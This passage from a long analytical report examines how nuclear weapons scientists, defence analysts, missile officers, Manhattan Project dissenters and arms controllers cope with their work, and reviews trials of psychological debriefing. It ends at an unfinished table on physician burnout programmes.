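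Secrecy helped turn these recruits into weapons scientists. In a passage from *Nuclear Rites* that appears in LASG's *Working with Secrets*, Gusterson writes that security investigations and daily secrecy made new staff a privileged, rather isolated elite and made them feel loyal to the group. These practices also put them under surveillance, which could lead them to monitor themselves. They learned to avoid anything that might look suspect, such as attending a peace activists' meeting.

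The secrecy rules also affected marriages. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) mentions a wife who learned what her husband was working on only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. Gusterson often noticed emotional distance between the scientists and their partners, which he attributed partly to secrecy and partly to the temperament of physicists. Without a comparison group of physicists in unclassified work, nobody can tell how much each contributed. But secrecy does weaken the kind of family support that was associated with better health among aid workers, since a designer who came home worried about a test could not explain why.

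### Tests and deterrence

Livermore's main product was nuclear tests, since other plants manufactured the weapons. A leading designer might spend 18 months preparing for a test and go weeks without a good night's sleep as the date approached. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, Gusterson writes that the laboratory tested people as much as weapons. Tests trained younger staff and settled who ranked above whom, so he regards them as rites of passage.

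Nuclear tests also made the scientists feel safe. A designer who correctly predicts an explosion feels in control of the bomb. Gusterson argues that this confidence spread to deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. That is poor reasoning, because a successful explosion under the Nevada desert is not evidence of how a frightened president will behave. Gusterson's account of how people come to feel safe is believable, but it is hard to check because he thinks part of the process was unconscious.

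Belief in deterrence made the work morally bearable. When Gusterson asked the scientists whether anyone would ever use the weapons and whether they had nightmares about nuclear war, they answered "No, of course not" both times. One former Vietnam protester had reasoned that conventional weapons actually killed people, while nuclear weapons would save lives by strengthening deterrence.

Gusterson also asked each scientist about the ethics of the work. They repeatedly told him that they thought about it but their colleagues did not. They can't all have been right about their colleagues. The laboratory gave them no place to discuss the subject, so each could mistake the others' silence for indifference, much as exhausted activists assume that everyone else is coping.

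Despite their conviction, some of the Christian scientists suffered greatly in the 1980s, when local churches attacked the laboratory, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*.

### The language of defence analysts

Carol Cohn studied the civilian analysts who work out how to threaten or fight a nuclear war, and who move between universities, think tanks and government. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes a two-week workshop she attended in 1984 and the year she then spent at a university centre for defence technology and arms control. She liked many of the analysts and found them unusually decent, which made their calm more puzzling to her.

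Cohn found part of her answer in their vocabulary. They called the burning of cities "countervalue attacks" and dead people "collateral damage". A "clean bomb" released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. Cohn compares two descriptions of the aftermath of a nuclear attack. In one, based on survivors' memories, black, hairless, faceless figures scream in the dust. In the other, an American general lists the problems that military communications would face. The general's language has no words for the victims, so nobody could use it to describe the first scene.

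The most useful evidence is Cohn's own experience. The more she talked in this language, the less frightened she was of nuclear war. She thinks the abstract terms, which she also found fun to say, kept the reality at a distance, gave her a false sense of control, and put her in the position of someone using the weapons instead of someone under them.

Two other outsiders have described a similar change. Gusterson told Dreifus that he no longer had bad dreams about nuclear war. Colleen Larkin, who read Cohn's article as a student and took it as a dare to master the language, now studies nuclear strategy. In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, Larkin (2025) admits she has sometimes felt frustrated with newcomers who recoil from the jargon and fall silent.

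All three began as wary outsiders, so their calm can't be explained by only calm people choosing this work. But the language may not have caused it. Gusterson was speaking in 2002, when many people who had never met a weapons designer had also stopped worrying about nuclear war. That doesn't explain why Cohn's fear shrank in the middle of the 1980s arms race, but anyone who spends every day on a frightening subject may get used to it, whatever words they use.

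### Numbness or conviction

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton offered a darker explanation for this kind of calm. He called it psychic numbing, which Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton* defines as a diminished capacity to feel. Numbing goes further than the emotional distancing of a climate scientist who leaves the subject at the office, because a numbed person has partly lost the ability to be upset by it.

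Some of what Gusterson saw fits this idea. Most of the scientists mentioned the human effects of their bombs only in passing, and he thinks such abstraction is essential to the work. MIT Technology Review retells his comparison of three men who had witnessed above-ground nuclear explosions. One called the result "impressive" and "interesting". The second had a "very heavy feeling" and lasting misgivings about his work. The third, who saw a smaller explosion, crouched in terror and wet himself. He eventually stopped working on such weapons.

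A simpler explanation would be that most of the scientists believed in their work. Someone who is sure that nobody will ever use a weapon has little reason to picture its victims, and so little distress to suppress.

The evidence leans towards this simpler explanation. The scientists were openly upset about other things, so they had not lost all capacity to feel. When the United States stopped testing in 1992, they talked about being thrown away, and one put up a sign on his office door that read "Will work for food". The second witness described his misgivings to an interviewer, so he was hardly suppressing them. A defender of Lifton could reply that the scientists were numb only to the victims, but that kind of numbing and sincere belief would produce much the same answers in an interview. If having nightmares and not having them both count as signs of harm, no interview could prove the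 theory wrong.

The scientists' belief in deterrence can be sincere and still be a product of their job. Most of them came for the physics and the equipment, and if their confidence in deterrence grew afterwards, they may have adopted the belief because it made working at the laboratory comfortable. They would then have no hidden illness, but their calm would not be evidence that deterrence is safe. Asking recruits about deterrence before their first day and again five years later would show how much their views change.

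Gusterson makes a similar argument about anti-nuclear activists, who he says had to embrace a feeling of vulnerability that the scientists suppressed. The MIT Technology Review critic disagrees. Activists he had interviewed told him that fear of their own deaths mattered less to them than responsibility for the world they would leave behind.

### The objection that Gusterson does not judge

The same critic thought the book's most serious fault was its refusal to take a moral position. Gusterson shows how pressure from colleagues silences a designer's doubts, then quotes philosophers who deny that anyone can say who is right. The critic accepts that people disagree about deterrence, but he thinks they share enough values, such as a duty to avoid causing pain, to argue about it properly.

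Gusterson's case for describing weapons scientists before judging them starts from his own ignorance, because as an activist he had devoted his life to undoing the work of people he had never met. He told Dreifus that an anthropologist who comes back unchanged hasn't done the fieldwork properly. In his essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, he says anthropologists can write down concerns that scientists share privately but hesitate to voice in public. Scientists would probably confide less in a visitor who had come to condemn them. He also let his subjects reply in the book, which ends with comments from nine of them, according to Danny Reviews' review of *Nuclear Rites*.

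Readers can easily mistake description for approval. MIT News reported that Gusterson had come to view weapons work as "important and honorable", but in the book passage it quotes, Gusterson uses those words to describe what the designer he debated believed.

Describing the scientists before judging them seems the right way to find out what the work does to people. But the moral question can't be put off indefinitely, because the answer affects how we should interpret their calm. If deterrence is a gamble with millions of lives, their calm is part of the danger, whereas if it is sound, they are at ease with useful work. In his later talk, Gusterson comes closer to taking a side, and asks the audience whether they share the scientists' faith that the missiles will always stay in their silos.

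### The laboratories after testing ended

More recently, the journalist Sarah Scoles talked to dozens of people who maintain the American nuclear arsenal and to others at the same laboratories who work to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Science Is the New Nuclear Deterrent*, Scoles (2024) found that they think a great deal about morality and that both groups tend to see their work as making the world more peaceful. Many had come for the research money and better computers, and found meaning in the applied work later. This is compatible with what Gusterson heard, because the scientists he spoke to also thought about ethics, though each did so alone. Scoles does not say in the article whether weapons scientists now discuss ethics with one another.

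Their complaints about work are more ordinary. In August 2013 a panel that met at Livermore heard about increased stress and reduced morale among technical staff in the weapons programme. Aftergood (2013), in *Nuclear Weapons Scientists Are Sad*, quotes the panel as blaming a combination of fewer resources and more work. This is thin evidence of how common the problem was, because the panel was passing on what people had told it and said the combination was "perceived, at least". But it matches the aid workers' surveys, in which workload and poor reward were closely linked to exhaustion. Science News' *‘Countdown’ takes stock of the U.S. nuclear weapons stockpile* picks out similar grievances from Scoles's book, including a scientist's remark that Los Alamos was in a "1950s bubble" and angry blog posts in which staff attacked their managers.

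Another concern is that designers now see explosions only in simulation. Turkle's *Virtual Nuclear Weapons Design and the Blur of Reality* describes a chamber at Los Alamos where people in 3D goggles stand "inside" a nuclear explosion. A senior Livermore designer told Turkle that pacing off the crater after a real test had changed him forever. His younger colleagues will not have that experience. Gusterson also warns that people may forget what such abstract weapons can do.

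This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. Seeing a real explosion did not trouble the first of Gusterson's three witnesses, and only one of the three gave up the work. Many of the scientists Scoles met must have joined after 1992, and they still think about morality. When older designers call younger ones "drunk drivers", they are mostly complaining about overconfidence in computer codes, which is a scientific failing more than a moral one.

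### Burnout among missile launch officers

Researchers have also used a burnout questionnaire with the Air Force staff who operate and guard land-based nuclear missiles. The Air Force asked the research organisation RAND to find out why misconduct was more common among them than in the rest of the service. For *Identifying Key Workplace Stressors Affecting Twentieth Air Force* (2014), Hardison, Rhodes and colleagues held discussions with 112 military staff and 15 spouses at three bases. The military staff also rated their stress and burnout from 1 to 7, and those who averaged 4 or more on the burnout scale were counted as burned out. The table shows five of the nine occupational groups.

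| Group | People | Stress (1–7) | Burnout (1–7) | Enjoys the job (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch officers | 13 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Cooks | 5 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Junior security staff | 20 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Security lieutenants | 11 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Senior security and maintenance staff | 19 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The cooks were as burned out as the officers who would launch the missiles, so responsibility for nuclear war is unlikely to be the main cause of their burnout. Twelve of the 13 officers complained in writing about leadership and the organisation's culture, and 11 about staffing. None of the study's 12 main themes concerned the morality of the weapons. But the Air Force commissioned the study and screens its nuclear staff for reliability, so an officer with moral doubts might not have raised them in front of colleagues.

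Hardison and colleagues suggest that enjoying a stressful job may protect people from burnout. The security lieutenants fit this, though burned-out people are also less likely to say they enjoy anything. The sample is tiny, since only 13 launch officers volunteered, while ninety are on duty at any hour. Hardison wanted a larger survey to confirm the results, and an Air Force spokesman quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missileer Burnout* pointed to other studies with thousands of participants.

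Andrew Neal, a former launch officer, told reporters that his generation saw the threat of full-scale nuclear war as "simply nonexistent". Livermore's designers took comfort from a similar belief, but Neal said it left his peers thinking their mission was not very critical. The designers had also chosen their work, whereas 71 of 99 launch officers in an earlier survey at one base had not, according to the Associated Press' *Study* (2013).

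### Comfort and questioning

Livermore gave its scientists much of what the launch officers lacked, including absorbing problems, good equipment and pride in the result. These conditions probably kept many of them well, although nobody measured this. They also seem to have narrowed what the scientists questioned.

The weapons scientists argued fiercely about technical matters. In the 1980s Livermore insisted that it could not be sure ageing weapons would work without testing them, and only one insider, the designer Ray Kidder, disagreed in public. In May 1993 a laboratory director told the energy secretary at a meeting that the laboratories could manage without tests if they kept the same resources. According to Gusterson's essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, Livermore then built a consensus around the opposite position. New lasers and supercomputers may have justified much of the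 later confidence, but the director made his offer before the laboratories had them. Some older scientists still disagreed in 1996. These arguments were about whether the bombs would work, and the scientists kept the question of whether to build them private.

Scientists who each believed that they alone worried about ethics might have been relieved to hear their colleagues talk about it, so none of this shows that comfort depends on silence. Larkin thinks people who study nuclear war probably need some compartmentalisation, but she wants insiders to listen to newcomers who recoil from the jargon, because they may be more alert to the human consequences. She once saw nuclear policy professionals nearly come to blows over civilian deaths in a "limited" nuclear exchange, and thinks such discomfort may help prevent the most reckless policies.

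A staff survey could easily miss the problem, because people who have stopped asking whether their work is right may sleep well and like their jobs. Low turnover would not be reassuring either. Some scientists did leave or protest, but one man interviewed in LASG's collection said, "The longer you stay in weapons work, the harder it is to leave." He and his colleagues could not list classified projects on a public CV.

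## Memoirs and archives of nuclear scientists and arms controllers

Leaving was also rare in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to Holdren in *Retrospective*, Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to quit on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed in making a bomb. Others protested from inside, stayed and regretted it, or tried to influence policy afterwards. They worked decades before questionnaires for burnout or moral injury existed, so the evidence is what they wrote at the time and said later.

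### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in early 1939 that a bomb might be possible, and he agonised for months over whether to work on it. In a 1989 interview (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*), he recalled asking his professor in Poland for advice in August 1939. The professor declined to give any, but said he would not do such work himself. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and Rotblat decided that Britain needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one.

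In January 1944 Rotblat joined Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. That March, by his account, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, he calls this "a disagreeable shock". Yet he stayed for months, and decided to leave only in October, when James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him that the Germans were not working on a bomb.

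Security officers then produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He easily showed that the accusation was false, but they still ordered him not to tell anyone why he was leaving. He and Chadwick agreed to say he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

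Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined out of fear of Germany, and he later tried to explain why they stayed. Most often they told him they were curious to see whether the calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought these scientists had a social conscience but were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work. As the one man who left, Rotblat was hardly a neutral judge of those who stayed, but he did not claim to be better than them, and wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if it happened again.

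He also had advantages that most of them lacked. He answered to Chadwick rather than to the laboratory's director, and he heard secret intelligence about Germany early.

### Wilson, who stayed

Robert Wilson led the group that ran the Los Alamos cyclotron, which Rotblat used for his experiments. In the documentary *Day After Trinity* (transcript from the American Archive of Public Broadcasting), filmed about 35 years later, Wilson said he could not understand why he had not walked away when Germany was defeated in May 1945. He knew of nobody who had left at that time. Rotblat had left about five months earlier, but he had been ordered to keep quiet about his reasons, so colleagues with similar doubts would have thought he was only worried about his wife. Knowing Rotblat's real reason would have shown Wilson that leaving was possible, though it might not have changed his mind.

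The pace of work also made it hard to think. The film's narrator says Los Alamos moved to six-day weeks shortly after American intelligence learned the German effort had failed. Wilson worked most nights until he nearly collapsed. Overwork wears aid workers out, but at Los Alamos it also seems to have postponed distress by leaving no time for doubts.

Wilson did organize one discussion, putting up notices for a meeting on the impact of "the gadget", as the scientists called the bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, tried to talk him out of it, then came and dominated it. Oppenheimer argued that the countries about to found the United Nations should do so knowing that such a weapon existed. The meeting was about whether to stop, but everyone agreed with Oppenheimer and went back to work as hard as they could, now with the added reason of having a bomb to demonstrate.

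When Wilson heard on 6 August 1945 that the bomb had destroyed Hiroshima, he felt so ill that he thought he would vomit. His wife, Jane, remembered him as very depressed. In the second part of the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's film *The Day after Trinity*, he says he was overwhelmed by the event and adds, "Still am." This sounds like moral injury, though nobody diagnosed it. He gave up his security clearance and weapons work, and stayed in the science he loved by spending his career building research accelerators.

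### Protest from Chicago

Organised dissent came mainly from the project's laboratory in Chicago, which had already finished much of its work on chain reactions and plutonium. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) says the Chicago scientists had more time and distance to reconsider than those at Los Alamos, which fits Wilson's memory of being too busy to think.

On 11 June 1945 seven of them, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, sent the government a secret report, *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control and start an arms race. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested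 its first bomb four years later, in 1949. The film's narrator says this was far sooner than anyone expected, an error that a document from the time can correct.

The committee also wrote that its members all lived with a "vision before our eyes of sudden destruction" in American cities. This resembles pre-traumatic stress, but they wrote it to persuade officials, and we can't tell from it whether any of them slept badly.

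Leo Szilard, a member of the committee, then petitioned the president. His first version asked that the bomb not be used at all in the current phase of the war. According to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, 59 people in Chicago signed it, but he rewrote it to gain wider support. The final version, Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July and has 70 signatures, including his own. It accepted that the country might have to use the bomb if Japan refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms. Only two of the seven members of Franck's committee, who had earlier dissented together, signed it.

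Szilard did not expect to succeed, but in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he told colleagues that it mattered to go on record "however small the chance" of influencing events. He pointed out that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though those Germans would have risked their lives by protesting. On this view, a protest can be worth making even if it fails, which gives people a way to live with powerlessness. Some members of Extinction Rebellion similarly felt obliged to act whatever the result.

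The petition failed. Neither the president nor the secretary of war saw it before Hiroshima, according to *Szilard Petition*. Later lists in the same government file sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and record when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the documents online, thinks officials used the lists to retaliate.

### Oppenheimer and the attempt to change policy

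Oppenheimer resigned as director of Los Alamos after the war and spoke to its scientists on 2 November 1945. In the speech, which the laboratory reprinted as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023), he called himself a "fellow worrier". He said they had built the bomb because it was "an organic necessity" and because a scientist cannot stop such a thing. He then proposed an international atomic energy commission, exchanges of scientists between countries, and an agreement to make no bombs.

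This mixture of inevitability and responsibility did not satisfy everyone. About two years later, Oppenheimer said that physicists had "known sin". Evidently not everyone at Los Alamos shared Wilson's distress. The physicist Freeman Dyson says in the film that many Los Alamos veterans were furious at Oppenheimer's remark, because they saw their work as an honest contribution to winning the war and felt he had no right to weep in public on their behalf.

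Robert Oppenheimer believed he could do the most good inside government. His brother Frank, also a physicist, wanted to teach the public about the bomb, but Robert thought there wasn't time. He advised Congress and chaired a committee that opposed developing the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead with it. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission declared Oppenheimer a security risk after a secret hearing, and the government never asked for his advice again.

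Oppenheimer's friends disagreed about how this affected him. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, said he was not the same person afterwards. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, Wilson agreed that Oppenheimer was very disappointed but thought that losing his official responsibilities had brought back the man Wilson had once admired. Wilson and Oppenheimer had quarrelled for years, because Wilson disliked Oppenheimer's part in Cold War policy and Oppenheimer thought that refusing all weapons work was not a solution either. Wilson may therefore have been more willing than Bethe to see some good in the loss. Still, people who cope with guilt by influencing policy depend on officials continuing to listen to them.

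### Memories and documents

These people told their stories many times, so we can check one telling against another. In the film, Wilson estimated that 30 to 50 people came to his meeting, but in the museum's April 1982 interview he said about 20. In the film he didn't quite know why Oppenheimer had objected, but in the interview he recalled a warning that he would get into trouble with the security officers. He also dated the meeting to between January and April 1945, before Germany surrendered, whereas the film places it just after the surrender.

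Rotblat's account of what Groves said also varied. In his article, Rotblat recalled Groves saying that the project's "real purpose" was to subdue the Soviets, but in the interview four years later he recalled this as one purpose. The first version suggests that the scientists had been deceived about the whole project, while the second suggests that a general was thinking ahead to the next war. Rotblat had admitted in the article that he was unsure of the exact words.

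Wilson may have remembered his motives as worse than they were, since guilt can make people forget doubts they had. He said in the film that leaving "was not in the air", although he had called a meeting about whether to go on. Memory is usually expected to err the other way, with pride leading people to remember doubts they didn't have.

People speaking at the time also leave out motives. In his farewell speech, Oppenheimer listed fear of the enemy, curiosity and a sense of adventure among the scientists' reasons, and warned that people's accounts of their motives may be inadequate. He did not mention careers, which Rotblat put on his own list 40 years later. Few people would bring up careers in front of the colleagues concerned.

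In a February 1960 interview (*J. Robert Oppenheimer*, American Institute of Physics), Oppenheimer praised the laboratory's communications and said that "no one ever had a problem alone". That may have been true of technical problems such as detonators, but Rotblat had a moral problem and was ordered not to discuss it. Secrecy also isolated people in Chicago. John Simpson, a young physicist who signed Szilard's petition, later recalled in *CERN Courier* that he had been unaware of what Franck, Szilard and others were doing.

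Most of the surviving accounts come from famous men, though the petition is a partial exception. At least 20 of its 70 signers had job titles such as junior chemist or research assistant, so dissent reached well below the laboratory's leaders. Oral historians have also interviewed some junior staff, including Murray Peshkin, who worked under the physicist Richard Feynman and discussed the moral questions in 2008 (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Murray Peshkin's Interview*). But Los Alamos had about 6,000 residents by 1944, and nobody can work out from a few dozen interviews how many of them felt guilty. Letters and memoirs do show that a scientist could leave in 1944, that others objected before Hiroshima, and that some remained distressed for 40 years.

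### Organisations built out of guilt and fear

Several of these scientists founded organisations. Wilson helped set up the Association of Los Alamos Scientists and the Federation of Atomic Scientists, now the Federation of American Scientists, according to *Robert Wilson (1914 - 2000)*. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the Franck Report, co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 to inform the public about nuclear danger, and edited it for many years.

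Rotblat organised the Atom Train, an exhibition that toured Britain. He then worked with the philosopher Bertrand Russell on what became the Pugwash Conferences. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War have met at these conferences since 1957 to discuss how to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. He died in 2005, more than 60 years after he left Los Alamos.

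A second job seems to have helped sustain him. He wanted to decide for himself how people would use his research, so he moved into medical physics and spent the rest of his academic career at a medical college and hospital, which he said gave him personal satisfaction. A patient's treatment may work within a month, while nuclear weapons may never be abolished. Pugwash also brought him together with former colleagues who shared his worries. The long-term environmental activists in California also combined a distant goal with smaller tasks they could finish.

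None of this settled his conscience. In the 1985 article he wrote that the question of whether people had learned enough not to repeat their mistakes kept "nagging" him. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* reports that he called his work on the project a traumatic experience. For a long time he didn't want to talk about leaving it. He finally wrote the article because John Holdren, who helped run the *Bulletin*, would do him a favour only if he did.

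Founding an organisation takes energy and friends, and the scientists most debilitated by guilt were probably the least able to do it, so the founders' experiences are weak evidence that it helps a guilty scientist. Regret could also come years after the work. Ted Taylor designed fission bombs at Los Alamos until 1956 and came to support abolishing nuclear weapons only in the 1960s, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Ted Taylor's Interview*.

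### Joanna Macy's despair workshops

Around 1980 a much larger group, most of whom had never worked on a weapon, campaigned for a "nuclear freeze", in which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. Joanna Macy, an American scholar of Buddhism and systems theory, ran workshops for people in despair about the arms race, and set out her method in *Despair and Personal Power in the Nuclear Age* (1983).

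Macy argued that grief and fear for the world are healthy, and do harm only when people suppress them. In her view, people hide these feelings because they are afraid of breaking down or seeming weak, and hiding them uses up energy and dulls the mind. More facts about warheads won't help someone in that state. She thought that once people express their pain in company, they see it as a sign of how closely they are connected to others, and have more energy to act.

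In one workshop exercise, people sat in pairs and completed sentences about what troubled them most in the world, while their partner listened without replying. They then shared their fear, anger or grief with the whole group. The leader encouraged them to see these feelings as a form of care, and the workshop ended with each person planning what to do next. Macy later arranged the work into four stages: gratitude, honouring one's pain for the world, seeing with new eyes, and going forth.

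Support for the method comes largely from people who have led or attended workshops. Many of them felt relieved and more energetic, but they had chosen to come, and time with sympathetic people might lift anyone's spirits. To test Macy's theory, researchers could randomly assign campaigners to a despair workshop or an equally friendly one on campaign planning, then check six months later who was less exhausted and who was still campaigning.

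The theory also assumes that calm people are suppressing something. This may be right for some of the climate scientists, but many of Livermore's weapons designers seem to have been calm because they trusted deterrence, so a workshop on buried grief would have had little to offer them.

### Arms controllers after New START

Arms controllers can lose decades of work when a treaty lapses, a difficulty that weapons designers don't face. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later the analysts Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein released a podcast episode, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), about the possible arms race and why anyone should bother with arms control treaties at all. They begin with cocktails and puns on 1980s pop songs. Climate scientists use dark humour in much the same way, though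 a podcast made to entertain is poor evidence of how its hosts feel in private.

In a franker essay from 2022, Catapult's *Studying Nuclear Policy Without Being Engulfed By Fear*, a nuclear policy expert describes learning about nuclear weapons as history and using the idea "that was then and this is now" to keep fear away. This emotional distancing worked until Russia invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on high alert. When relatives asked simple questions, such as whether they would survive a nuclear war, the expert had no good answers and felt "more useless than ever".

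The essay also describes an older expert whose voice trembled as he complained that nobody cared about nuclear weapons any more. He seems to have been angry that people were ignoring the danger, while the younger writer was troubled that expertise was no help to frightened relatives. In response, the writer stopped insisting that nuclear war mattered more than drought, police violence or the pandemic, and listened to what other people feared. That may be easier to live with, but if everyone in the field did the same, they would have trouble getting a treaty.

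Arms controllers have seen little progress since February. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August that the two sides were not talking and that Washington had not taken up Moscow's offer to keep the old limits because it wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

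*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), a Russian state media article, reports that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on the same statement in 1985, before most of the treaties that have since lapsed were signed.

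## Trials of debriefing, counselling and changes to working conditions

Many people left Joanna Macy's despair workshops feeling better, but they might have recovered anyway. A randomised trial can help to show whether a remedy works. Researchers choose at random who receives it and who goes without or waits, so the two groups start out similar on average, even in things nobody measured, such as temperament or the state of their marriages. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the remedy is the likely cause.

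Because trials use different questionnaires, reviewers often convert the results to a standardised effect size. This is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores are spread. Suppose the average exhaustion score is 14 among staff who took a course and 18 among those who didn't, with a standard deviation of 9. The effect size is 4 divided by 9, or 0.44. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.44 means the average person who took the course is less exhausted than about 67 per cent of those who didn't. With an effect of 0.2 the figure would be 58 per cent, and with no effect it would be 50.

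Few trials involve climate scientists, aid workers, activists, nuclear scientists or public health staff. Much of the best evidence comes from doctors, nurses, accident victims and office workers. It may not carry over completely, because employers can change working conditions such as doctors' shifts but not other sources of distress, such as the forecast for a coral reef.

### Single-session debriefing

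In psychological debriefing, people recount a traumatic event soon after it happens, usually in a single session with a leader. They describe the facts, then their thoughts and feelings, and the leader assures them that such reactions are normal. The method grew out of efforts to keep up soldiers' morale after combat and spread to civilian life in the 1980s. Employers have used it with police officers, Red Cross staff and train drivers. Some banks and British police forces made it compulsory, assuming it would prevent PTSD and perhaps lawsuits.

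Rose, Bisson and colleagues' *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (2002) is a systematic review published by Cochrane. The updated review covers 15 trials of 30 to 1,745 participants each, mostly patients who had recently had an accident, a burn or another injury. Most of the trials scored poorly for quality.

Debriefing did not prevent PTSD in these trials. One to four months after the event, people who were debriefed had slightly worse symptoms than people who were not, a difference of 0.11 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance. Between six and 13 months, the difference was 0.26 standard deviations and just statistically significant. Debriefed people also had about twice the odds of dropping out.

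The clearest sign of harm comes from a trial with burns patients, in which the debriefed group had 2.5 times the odds of PTSD after 13 months. If 10 in every 100 such patients would have developed PTSD without debriefing, debriefing would raise the number to about 22 (plausible range 12 to 36). However, the debriefed patients happened to have worse burns and a stronger sense that their lives had been in danger. Adjusting for their initial distress did not change the result, but more people dropped out of one group than the other, which could also have distorted it.

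A second trial, with road accident victims, also suggests that debriefing can do harm. Those who were most distressed at the start did worse three years later if they had been debriefed, though only 61 people were still taking part by then. There is therefore fairly good evidence that debriefing fails to prevent PTSD, but the claim that it causes PTSD rests on two trials with known flaws. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Psychological Debriefing for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* classes debriefing as potentially harmful and without research support.

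The trial closest to aid work involved 1,050 soldiers on a peacekeeping mission. Researchers divided them into 62 groups, of which 23 had a group debriefing, 20 had a class about stress and 19 had neither. They followed the soldiers for nine months and found no differences between the three conditions. Rose and colleagues did not include this trial in their pooled figures, and they draw no general conclusion about group debriefing. But the trial was large, and its result is discouraging for aid agencies that debrief whole teams.

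### Why debriefing might do harm

Therapists who treat PTSD also ask patients to relive the event, but they do this repeatedly, until the memory becomes less distressing. A single session may bring back the memory without easing the distress. Rose and colleagues also suggest that hearing about symptoms can make people expect them, and that people who feel ashamed may get worse if they have to go over the event. Shame is common in moral injury, so this risk could apply to an aid worker who had to turn a family away.

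They suggest that putting an event out of mind may be healthy for some people, and that debriefing interferes with it. This gives some support to the climate scientists who defend emotional distancing, but only indirectly, because distancing yourself from rising seas throughout a career is different from putting a car crash out of mind for a month.

These results don't mean that people should avoid talking. In the trials, everyone in the treated group had a session at a set time and on a set subject, whether or not they were ready. Rose and colleagues think it may be safer to let people tell as much of the story as they want. Most people recover from a traumatic event without treatment, which probably explains why so many practitioners were convinced that debriefing worked. They saw their clients improve and had no untreated group for comparison.

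### Treatment for people with symptoms

Longer treatment for people who are already struggling looks more promising. Rose and colleagues cite four trials of multi-session therapy, all of which reported benefits. One followed 132 bus drivers for six months after they had been attacked or abused, an experience that partly resembles that of threatened health officials. Another compared cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on unhelpful thoughts and habits, with supportive counselling in people with acute stress disorder. The cognitive behavioural therapy did better, which suggests that the kind of help matters, not just having someone to talk to.

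Giving several sessions to everyone who has been through a traumatic event is harder to justify. Roberts, Kitchiner and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple session early psychological interventions for the prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder*, found some benefits but had little confidence in the trials and did not recommend the practice.

Rose and colleagues favour checking people after a traumatic event and treating those who develop a disorder. For aid agencies, that means interviewing people with high questionnaire scores before sending them to therapy, because most high scorers in the MSF study had no disorder.

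### Support from colleagues

Peer support schemes rely on colleagues to notice who needs help. In Trauma Risk Management, which began in the British armed forces, trained members of a unit check on workmates after a traumatic event and encourage those who are struggling to seek treatment. *A cluster randomized controlled trial to determine the efficacy of Trauma Risk Management* (Greenberg, Langston and colleagues, 2010) studied the scheme in a military population. The trial randomised groups rather than individuals, which suits a scheme shared by a whole unit.

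The scheme avoids some of debriefing's likely faults because it doesn't require everyone to relive the event, but that alone doesn't make it effective. Greenberg also has a conflict of interest, since he helped develop the scheme and is clinical director of March on Stress, a company that works on mental health in organisations. The company says he has led most of the research on the scheme. Trials by people with no stake in it would be more persuasive, particularly in civilian workplaces, where staff can more easily ignore a colleague's advice.

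Simpler forms of support from colleagues have also had trials. Panagioti, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2017), in *Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians*, include three with doctors:

| Programme | Doctors | Comparison | First follow-up | Effect on exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
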